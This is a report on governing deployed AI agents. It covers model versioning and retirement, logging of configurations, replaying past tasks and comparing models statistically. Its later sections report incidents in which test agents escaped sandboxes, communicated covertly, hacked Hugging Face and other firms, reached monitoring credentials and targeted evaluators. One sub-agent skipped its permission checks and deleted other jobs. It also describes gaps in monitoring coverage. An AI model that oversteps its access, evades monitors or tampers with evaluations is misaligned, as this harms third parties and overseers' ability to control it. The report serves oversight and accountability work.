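| OpenAI | Previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| DigitalOcean | Models on its platform | 14 days |

OpenAI may shut down a model on a faster timeline if safety or compliance concerns require it. A deployer should look up the shutdown date for its own model, because general rules can mislead. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own service, but tells those who use it through a cloud platform to check which dates apply to them.

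Requests to a retired model fail, so an agent stops working if the company hasn't switched models by the retirement date. A model's working life can be short. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its identifier. If an applicant in France sues a recruiter three years after a rejection, the model used in the decision will probably no longer be available, so the recruiter will have to explain the decision from the log.

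Until a model retires, a deployer can reduce unexpected changes by pinning it, which means requesting one exact version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never updates the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) behind an existing identifier. Some older models also have aliases, shorter names that point to the most recent dated version, so an agent that requests an alias can get a new model without anyone at the deployer choosing it.

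Even a pinned model can behave differently from one month to the next. Anthropic warns that it may change the software around the model, such as the safety classifiers and the router that directs requests, occasionally causing minor differences. Other suppliers may update the model itself without changing its name. According to its *Model release notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the service for developers in February 2026 to make the model's answers more measured.

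A deployer can watch for hidden changes to the model by giving the agent the same small set of test tasks every day. If the results shift and the deployer has changed nothing, it should ask the supplier first.

### What each log entry must record about the configuration

To connect an action with the configuration that produced it, investigators need to be able to find the following from each log entry:

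- the exact identifier of the model that the agent requested and of the one that answered, including any diversion by the supplier;
- the supplier's platform and the settings sent with the request;
- the full text of the standing instructions;
- the available tools, with their versions and descriptions, because the model chooses a tool partly from its description;
- the agent's permissions at that moment;
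- the versions of the documents and stored memories that the agent could read;
- the version of the harness, including its policy checks and approval rules.

Copying all this into every entry would waste space, so the company can store each configuration once, calculate a fingerprint of it, and put only the fingerprint in the entries. It then has to keep the stored configurations for as long as the log, preferably in its own systems. OpenAI used to let developers store reusable instructions on its servers and refer to them by an identifier, but set the feature to shut down on 30 November 2026. A company that had logged only the identifiers and never copied the text could lose its record of what its agents had been told to do.

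Without these details, investigators can blame the wrong change. Suppose the company in the email case edits the service agent's instructions on Monday. On Wednesday the agent's model alias starts pointing to a new model, and on Thursday complaints double. If the log contains only the alias, every entry that week has the same model name. The new instructions look like the only change, so staff restore the old ones, and the complaints continue.

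With the exact identifiers, staff could compare Tuesday's tasks with Thursday's, since both ran with the new instructions but on different models. The comparison would suggest that the model was the cause but wouldn't prove it, since a sale that began on Thursday might have brought in more difficult customers. If the company had changed the instructions and the model in the same minute, staff couldn't use the log to separate their effects, because no task would have run with only one of the changes. They would have to rerun past tasks with the old instructions on the new model and the new instructions on the old one.

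### Which changes call for a review

A company can't review every small edit in full. IMDA recommends defining in advance what triggers a review, and lists four kinds of trigger. Technical triggers include a new model or a modified tool, and regulatory triggers include new compliance requirements. Environmental triggers are changes in the business or in the agent's work, such as when an agent built for parcel enquiries starts to receive complaints about faulty goods. Performance triggers are changes in the agent's behaviour, such as more errors or unusual actions.

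Someone has to notice each of these triggers. A new version of a tool can start a review automatically, but complaints about faulty goods may increase so slowly that no single day seems to call for a review. Regular reviews, say every three months, would catch some gradual changes. A change in performance can trigger a review only if somebody is already measuring the agent's behaviour from its logs.

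IMDA also suggests grading changes by risk:

| Grade | IMDA's examples | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Refining a prompt | Lighter review |
| Material | Updating the model, adjusting the agent's autonomy | Possibly a full governance review |
| Critical | Changes that affect high-stakes decisions | Possibly an immediate new risk assessment |

The examples are sensible defaults, but the type of change doesn't reliably predict its effect. Changing "ask a human before you send any email" to "ask a human before you send any unusual email" is only a prompt refinement, but most emails might then go out without approval. A new model in an agent that summarises internal meetings may matter much less. It would be safer to grade a change by the worst action it could make possible, and to have someone other than its author assign the grade. In the EU, the company also has to check whether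 a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification.

### Replaying past tasks

When an agent's model changes, its log gives reviewers examples of the work this agent actually does, which general benchmarks lack. Reviewers can replay a past task from the log, running it again with simulated tools to see what another configuration would do.

The company first chooses which logged tasks to replay. A random sample will probably miss rare dangers, so staff should add tasks that involve large payments, sensitive data or past incidents, and analyse these separately so that they don't distort the averages. If the company deletes the full text of its traces after a few weeks to protect privacy, it can replay only recent tasks. It also needs a justification under data protection law for using customers' messages in replays.

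In the email case, the new model receives the employee's original request, the standing instructions and the list of tools. When the model calls a tool to check the parcel's status, the simulator returns the recorded answer that it is at a depot. When the model calls a tool to send an email, the simulator stores the draft and reports success without sending it. The check for card numbers can run normally. Because the reviewer approved the old model's draft, that approval can't be reused for the new one, and the replay records only whether the agent waited for approval.

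Staff should run the old model through the same replay as the new one. If they compared the new model's simulated results with the old model's live results, a flaw in the simulator could look like a difference between the models.

Staff then have to decide what counts as a good result. Requiring the new model to reproduce the old output exactly is too strict, since two polite emails can use different words. A test can instead check whether the output meets stated conditions, such as the email agent's draft containing no address other than customer A's. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), a study of agents whose skills change over time, compared these two kinds of test. Under exact matching, the pass rate fell by 26.2 percentage points when the researchers reworded the inputs. Under condition-based testing, the pass rate was 5.8 points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones.

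The old record can also be wrong. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately recorded faulty outputs of 60 skills as verified. The tests then blocked 31% of correct fixes because they differed from the faulty record. Letting the system retire conditions that no longer held reduced this to 8%, with almost no increase in missed faults. A difference between a replay and the log is therefore a reason to look at the task, and the new model may be right.

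### Comparing the models task by task

Suppose the company replays 2,000 logged tasks with both models and checks every result against its structural policies. The old model breaks a policy in 20 tasks and the new one in 32. In 12 tasks, both models break a policy.

| | New model complies | New model breaks policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model complies | 1,960 | 20 | 1,980 |
| Old model breaks policy | 8 | 12 | 20 |
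| Total | 1,968 | 32 | 2,000 |

An analyst who ignored the matching would compare 1.0% with 1.6%, as if each model had worked on a different set of 2,000 tasks. The standard test for two separate samples divides the difference by its standard error, the amount by which such differences typically vary by chance:

z = 0.006 ÷ 0.00358 ≈ 1.68, which gives p ≈ 0.09

The p-value means that if the two models were equally likely to break a policy, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. Many analysts would call this result inconclusive.

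But both models worked on the same tasks. On 1,972 of them they had the same outcome, so those tasks don't help to show which model is worse. On the other 28, exactly one model broke a policy. If neither model were worse, each of the 28 would be like a coin toss, and the company would expect about 14 on each side. It got 8 and 20. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is:

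p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,8)] ÷ 2²⁸ = 2 × 4,791,323 ÷ 268,435,456 ≈ 0.036

Here C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 28. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It gives a clearer answer because some tasks are difficult for any model, and matching removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If the models had failed on entirely different tasks, the same totals of 20 and 32 would have given a p-value of about 0.13.

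The new model's violation rate is an estimated 0.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.1. The p-value doesn't measure the size of this increase. For an agent that answers 500 customers a day, the estimate means about three more violations daily, though the true figure could plausibly be from less than one to nearly six. The manager should decide how large an increase would be acceptable before seeing the results. If nothing has changed, a company that tests 20 policies separately should still expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance.

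Somebody then has to read the 28 traces, because the counts don't measure how serious each violation is. This would take nine to eleven hours at the rate Barke and colleagues' experts diagnosed failed runs. The manager may accept the 20 new violations if they are emails sent a few minutes after the permitted hour, but if one of them discloses a customer's medical details, correcting eight less serious mistakes may not make up for it.

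The company might edit the instructions to prevent the 20 failures and replay the tasks again. It should also replay logged tasks it hasn't used before, since the edit may have fixed only those 20 cases.

### Where replay stops working

A recorded response can be reused only for the request that produced it. In the email case, the old records agent searched for all orders from customer A's street. If the new model searches by order number instead, the log contains no response to that query, even though it is a better one. Replays of long tasks are the most likely to run into this problem. If the new model repeats the old step 90% of the time at each call, only about 48% of replays of a task with seven tool calls will reach the end on recorded responses.

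The company could have another AI model invent the missing response, but that response might be wrong. It could restore a copy of the database as it stood at the time, which is more reliable but takes more work. It could also stop the replay at the first step where the new model acts differently and judge only that step. In the email case, this would show that the new model had avoided the over-broad search, but not what it would have written to the customer.

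Replays that can't finish should go into the results as undecided. If the company leaves out 150 of them, it removes many of the tasks on which the new model behaved most differently, and the two models will look more alike than they are.

Outputs also vary between runs of the same model. If a model breaks a policy in 30% of its attempts at a task, five replays raise the chance of seeing the violation at least once from 30% to about 83%. IMDA recommends repeating tests for this reason. In the example, some of the 28 differences probably arose by chance, so staff should repeat those tasks before they attribute any one difference to the model. They may not be able to repeat a request exactly. The latest version of Anthropic's service no longer has the "temperature" setting, which controlled how much a model's outputs varied, and requests that include it fail.

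Past tasks also reflect what people thought the old agent could do. If it struggled with spreadsheets, staff will have stopped sending them, and the log will contain few spreadsheet tasks for testing its replacement. A more capable model might also use an existing permission in a new way, for example by writing a program that downloads the whole customer database to answer one question. Testers have to invent tasks for these cases, starting from what the agent's permissions allow.

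Finally, the old model may no longer be available. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but gives no date. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep a copy. Everyone else should replay a standard set of tasks on the old model several times while it still works. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 have until 22 January 2027 to do this.

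### Running both models, then releasing gradually

After the replay, the company can give both models the same live requests but let only the old model's actions take effect. The new model can still run real read-only database searches, so it gets real results even when its query differs from the old model's. The simulator still intercepts any action that would send, pay or change something.

Running the new model in parallel with the old one tests it on current work that the log may lack, without putting customers at risk from its actions. But this roughly doubles the cost of using models and sends customers' data to a second model. It also can't show how a conversation with the new model would have continued, because the customer answers the old model's email.

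The next step is to let the new model act on a small share of the work. If 5% of 500 daily customers get the new model, it handles 25 tasks a day. Reviewers would need about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. That would take 120 days, twice Anthropic's minimum notice period, compared with six days if the new model ran in parallel on all 500 daily tasks. A small release is therefore a poor way to search for rare faults, but it is better for finding problems that appear only when actions are real, such as customers misunderstanding the new model's emails.

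A company can also limit a release by restricting what the agent may do. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, safer tools or lower-risk systems. From October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on non-critical systems with less sensitive data, and blocked connections to outside tools through MCP. It is now extending access to other agencies and plans to include contractors later. GovTech was deploying these agents for the first time, but the same limits would suit a new model in an existing agent.

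The company should also keep the old configuration ready and decide in advance what would make it switch back, such as a single disclosure of another customer's data. Switching back can do harm. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that after a successful upgrade, reverting to the old version could spoil more judgements than the upgrade had. Staff may also have adapted their instructions to the new model, so the company should restore the old instructions along with the old model.

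### What the accountable person signs

The accountable person's approval should identify one exact configuration by its fingerprint and list the approved tasks. The approval file should include the replay results, the undecided cases, the violations the person accepted and why, any staff objections, and the next review date. In UK finance, the file would also be evidence that the person took reasonable steps.

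The signature means little if the person can't refuse the new model. In the worked example, the manager might reject it because of the extra violations, with the old model due to retire in three weeks. They would then need the authority to choose a third model, restrict the agent to drafting, or switch it off and give the work back to people. Each option takes preparation, so the review should begin when the supplier announces the retirement.

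An order like the one in June leaves no time for a review. For agents that have to keep running, the accountable person can approve a substitute model in advance, preferably from a different supplier, and have staff replay recent tasks on it every few months. The approval can limit what the agent may do on the substitute, for example by requiring a human to check every email until a full review is complete. For other agents, it may be enough to agree in advance to stop them.

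## What do AI companies record about their own agents, and who reads it?

AI companies also give agents much of their own work, sometimes using models they don't sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes heavy use of Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other agentic work. If one of these agents goes wrong, there may be no customer to complain, so outsiders depend on what the company recorded and chooses to publish.

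### Two early proposals

In 2023, when agents could still do little, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, described a hypothetical assistant that a user asks to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer, the deployer, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so the case raises the same problem of many hands as the customer email.

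Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity can be a company, so the proposal doesn't require a named person to be accountable. They would decide who failed by comparing each party's conduct with a set of agreed practices. They suggest seven initial practices, including automatic monitoring and ways to attribute an agent's actions.

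*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, focuses on the information needed for such judgements. It assesses three measures: identifiers showing which agents are involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Each can be more or less intrusive, and the paper also considers how they would affect privacy and the concentration of power.

Companies have since adopted parts of all three. ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, and OpenTelemetry's field names give developers a common way to log activity. Real-time monitoring has spread less evenly, and in 2026 it was missing from tests in which agents broke into other companies' systems.

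### How much of its agents' work Anthropic checks

Anthropic published figures on its internal monitoring in a 186-page Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of that report, explains that two AI monitors examine internal traffic after the event. Both read the model's output, and one also reads its input.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
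|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The full coverage in the first row is limited, because a monitor that reads only the output may detect that an agent deleted a folder but not whether the user asked for that. The fuller monitor reads about half of the text from agent software at some point. A second stage then removes false alarms and passes about 50 traces a week to Anthropic's researchers, who read them by hand.

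Fifty traces may be enough if the earlier stages select the right ones, but those stages have little to select from in the 0.2% category. If the monitor picks calls at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of checking at least one call from an agent that makes 200, and a single call may look harmless without the rest. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in this category.

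Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. That is a sensible precaution, but readers of the public version can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

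One incident in the report shows why logging matters. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one sub-agent deleted many other jobs on the cluster. Staff found out because the jobs disappeared.

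Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but says it can't confirm this because there is no record to check. It says new controls would very likely have blocked the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. At the time of the report, its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

A second failure involved people chatting with models, but the lesson about logging also applies to agents. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody received a list of suspicious chats to review,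 and the lack of alerts looked the same as a lack of misuse. Anthropic could check which it was only because it had kept transcripts, which it later searched with another model. Apart from Anthropic's own deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that before July 2026 it was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in "a significant majority" of its internal coding agents' work. The account doesn't give a percentage, the number of alerts that people read, or how long the company keeps the records.

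OpenAI has since made this monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during trial-and-error training or an evaluation. For its Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. Alerts go to researchers and security engineers. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This means that people who can act on the log are alerted to problems in it, although 30 minutes is much longer than the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took.

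The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework propose automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning once the model is capable enough to undermine human control. They give no figures for how much of the company's agent activity anyone records or reviews today, so an outsider can't compare Google DeepMind with Anthropic on this point.

### The officers in charge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and checks whether the work gets enough resources. The officer and the chief executive decide whether the assessment in each Risk Report is adequate and give the report final approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps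 govern Anthropic, then receive the decision and the report.

The policy gives this officer more causal power than most accountable people have, because the officer can refuse to approve a model. But that power doesn't guarantee that they'll know what an agent did. The sub-agent that deleted the jobs, for example, left no record for them to read. The policy also concerns catastrophic risk, so it doesn't settle who answers for an internal agent that causes ordinary damage.

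In its policy, Anthropic promises an "eyes on everything" state once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. Having such logs before that stage would be safer, since agents already do much of the work.

The policy also covers cases where the officer is part of the problem. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer must be able to receive these reports. If a report concerns the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report and could notice if the public version left out something important.

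OpenAI assigns responsibility mainly to companies. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The framework lists several senior posts, such as the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer, but gives them the right to propose changes to the document, which is different from a duty to answer for an agent. It refers readers to another OpenAI policy for details of who decides on deployment.

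### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped the sandboxes. They exchanged messages through a shared software service and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

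OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected it on 16 July and knew that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

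OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent posting messages and gaining internet access it should not have had. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Security staff rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. One group had seen the warning and another had the authority to stop the tests, so neither met the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

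The surviving records were nevertheless detailed. OpenAI could date the first message to 12 May, more than two months before its alert, and could follow the agents' reasoning at each later stage. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. This supports its explanation that agents kept trying ever riskier methods on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

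Agents that can reach a company's internal systems may also be able to reach its evidence of what they did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The agents also targeted automated systems that evaluate models, although Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that the records those systems reviewed were ultimately unaffected. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

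Anthropic found its incidents by reading old logs. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, which are individual test sessions whose actions the company logs for review (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

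If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six that involved break-ins. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews only afterwards, on a sample of transcripts. The logs were detailed enough to reveal the break-ins within two days, but for three months nobody had looked for them.

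Anthropic could also see from the transcripts how the models differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered that the system might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. These descriptions rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which can omit what influenced them, so Anthropic is also rerunning the models in altered environments and examining their internal states.

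All three incidents took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet through a misconfigured test. Anthropic's decision to reread its logs may have helped OpenAI discover its own problem, though OpenAI's account doesn't establish why Irregular checked when it did.

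A developer may not hold the records. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 122 times with models from both companies, this time deliberately giving them internet access. According to ai.rud.is, agents took unauthorised action against real targets in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its Risk Report in mid-August.

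### Who answered for the incidents

Both companies accepted responsibility as organisations. OpenAI wrote that its incident "should never have occurred", paused some training and moved staff to safety and security. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, even though its testing partner had contributed to the failure. Neither account names an executive who approved the tests or who had to explain them.

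Anthropic describes its approach as a blameless postmortem, a practice from software engineering in which investigators look for weaknesses in the system instead of culprits. This makes sense because employees who expect punishment may hide logs, and someone could have kept quiet about a failure as rare as six faulty runs among 141,006. But a blameless investigation cannot establish whether a senior person ignored a warning they should have acted on. OpenAI says it has now set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its public account doesn't identify those people, even by job title.

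In Bovens' terms, the companies gave an account but largely chose their own forum and consequences. Regulators may change that. The UK's Information Commissioner has made enquiries, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which might put tests on unreleased models outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Act would apply least to the tests in which developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

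### What the EU code and California's law require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security is unusually specific about people. Signatories have to define who is responsible for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, at four levels:

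- oversight, for example by a committee of the board;
- ownership, by managers who run the work that creates the risk;
- support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer;
- assurance, for example by the head of internal audit.

The code also requires the company to give these people suitable resources, including staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". A risk officer who can't see the logs of internal agents could therefore argue that the company is failing to meet its commitment. Under the code, the company decides how much access is appropriate, and it doesn't have to publish anyone's name.

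California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure its implementation, and how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Unlike the code, the law doesn't require particular levels of responsibility or specify what resources and information the responsible people should receive, so a company can meet the governance requirement by describing a committee.

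SB 53 does more to expose problems. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a test agent that steals another company's credentials might not qualify.

OpenAI's governance framework is its public response to both sets of rules. For the EU, it covers board-level oversight but does not name who holds the other three roles in the code. The document is a summary, so the full version that the code requires may assign them.

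### What outside assessors can see

Assessors had substantial access even before the July incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies did not have it remove anything from the public version that was important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but METR risks its reputation by saying it.

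A reviewer can have access to a company's models without having access to the records of what its agents did at work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes an earlier assessment of Anthropic, for which METR also saw five passages missing from the public Risk Report and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence is useful, but Anthropic had written or selected all of it.

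In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

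The most important difference may be scope. An assessor with an employee's access can come across a problem that nobody thought to mention, such as a cluster where agents leave no logs, while an assessor with an agreed scope has to know enough to ask about it. But four organisations with different methods may notice things that six people from one organisation would miss.

Both companies keep the final say over redacting some confidential material. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides a partial check by requiring formal external reviewers to comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified and whether they hid anything material. But the policy requires such a review only when a Risk Report is both heavily redacted and about a model capable enough to automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Assessors at either company would have more leverage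 if they could always say that they disagreed with a redaction, even without revealing what it covered.

### What business customers can obtain

Customers get much less than the assessors, but enough to build a log of their own agents. OpenAI has offered large ChatGPT customers an interface for exporting conversations and related records since 2024, and Anthropic introduced a similar one for Claude in 2025. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can also send records of its tool use to a customer's own systems through OpenTelemetry. These records leave out the text of users' requests unless the customer chooses to include it.

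Suppliers keep their own copies mainly to detect misuse. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic says it caught some attacks only by looking across many requests over time, including attacks in which someone used a customer's stolen account against that customer's own systems. Thirty days may be enough for that purpose, but it is far shorter than the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems, so a recruiter can't treat the supplier's copy as its archive.

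The exported text may also differ from what the model wrote. Anthropic gives users a summary of the model's reasoning to make it harder for competitors to train their own models on Claude's outputs. With Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to shorten and rewrite much of the commentary between tool calls. If Fable 5 writes that it is searching the whole street because it has no house number, the customer's log might contain only Haiku 4.5's paraphrase.

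Both companies' developer services return the name of the model that answered and a separate identifier for each request. A deployer should log both with every model call. The supplier can use the request identifier to look for its own record of the call, provided the deployer asks before the supplier deletes that record.
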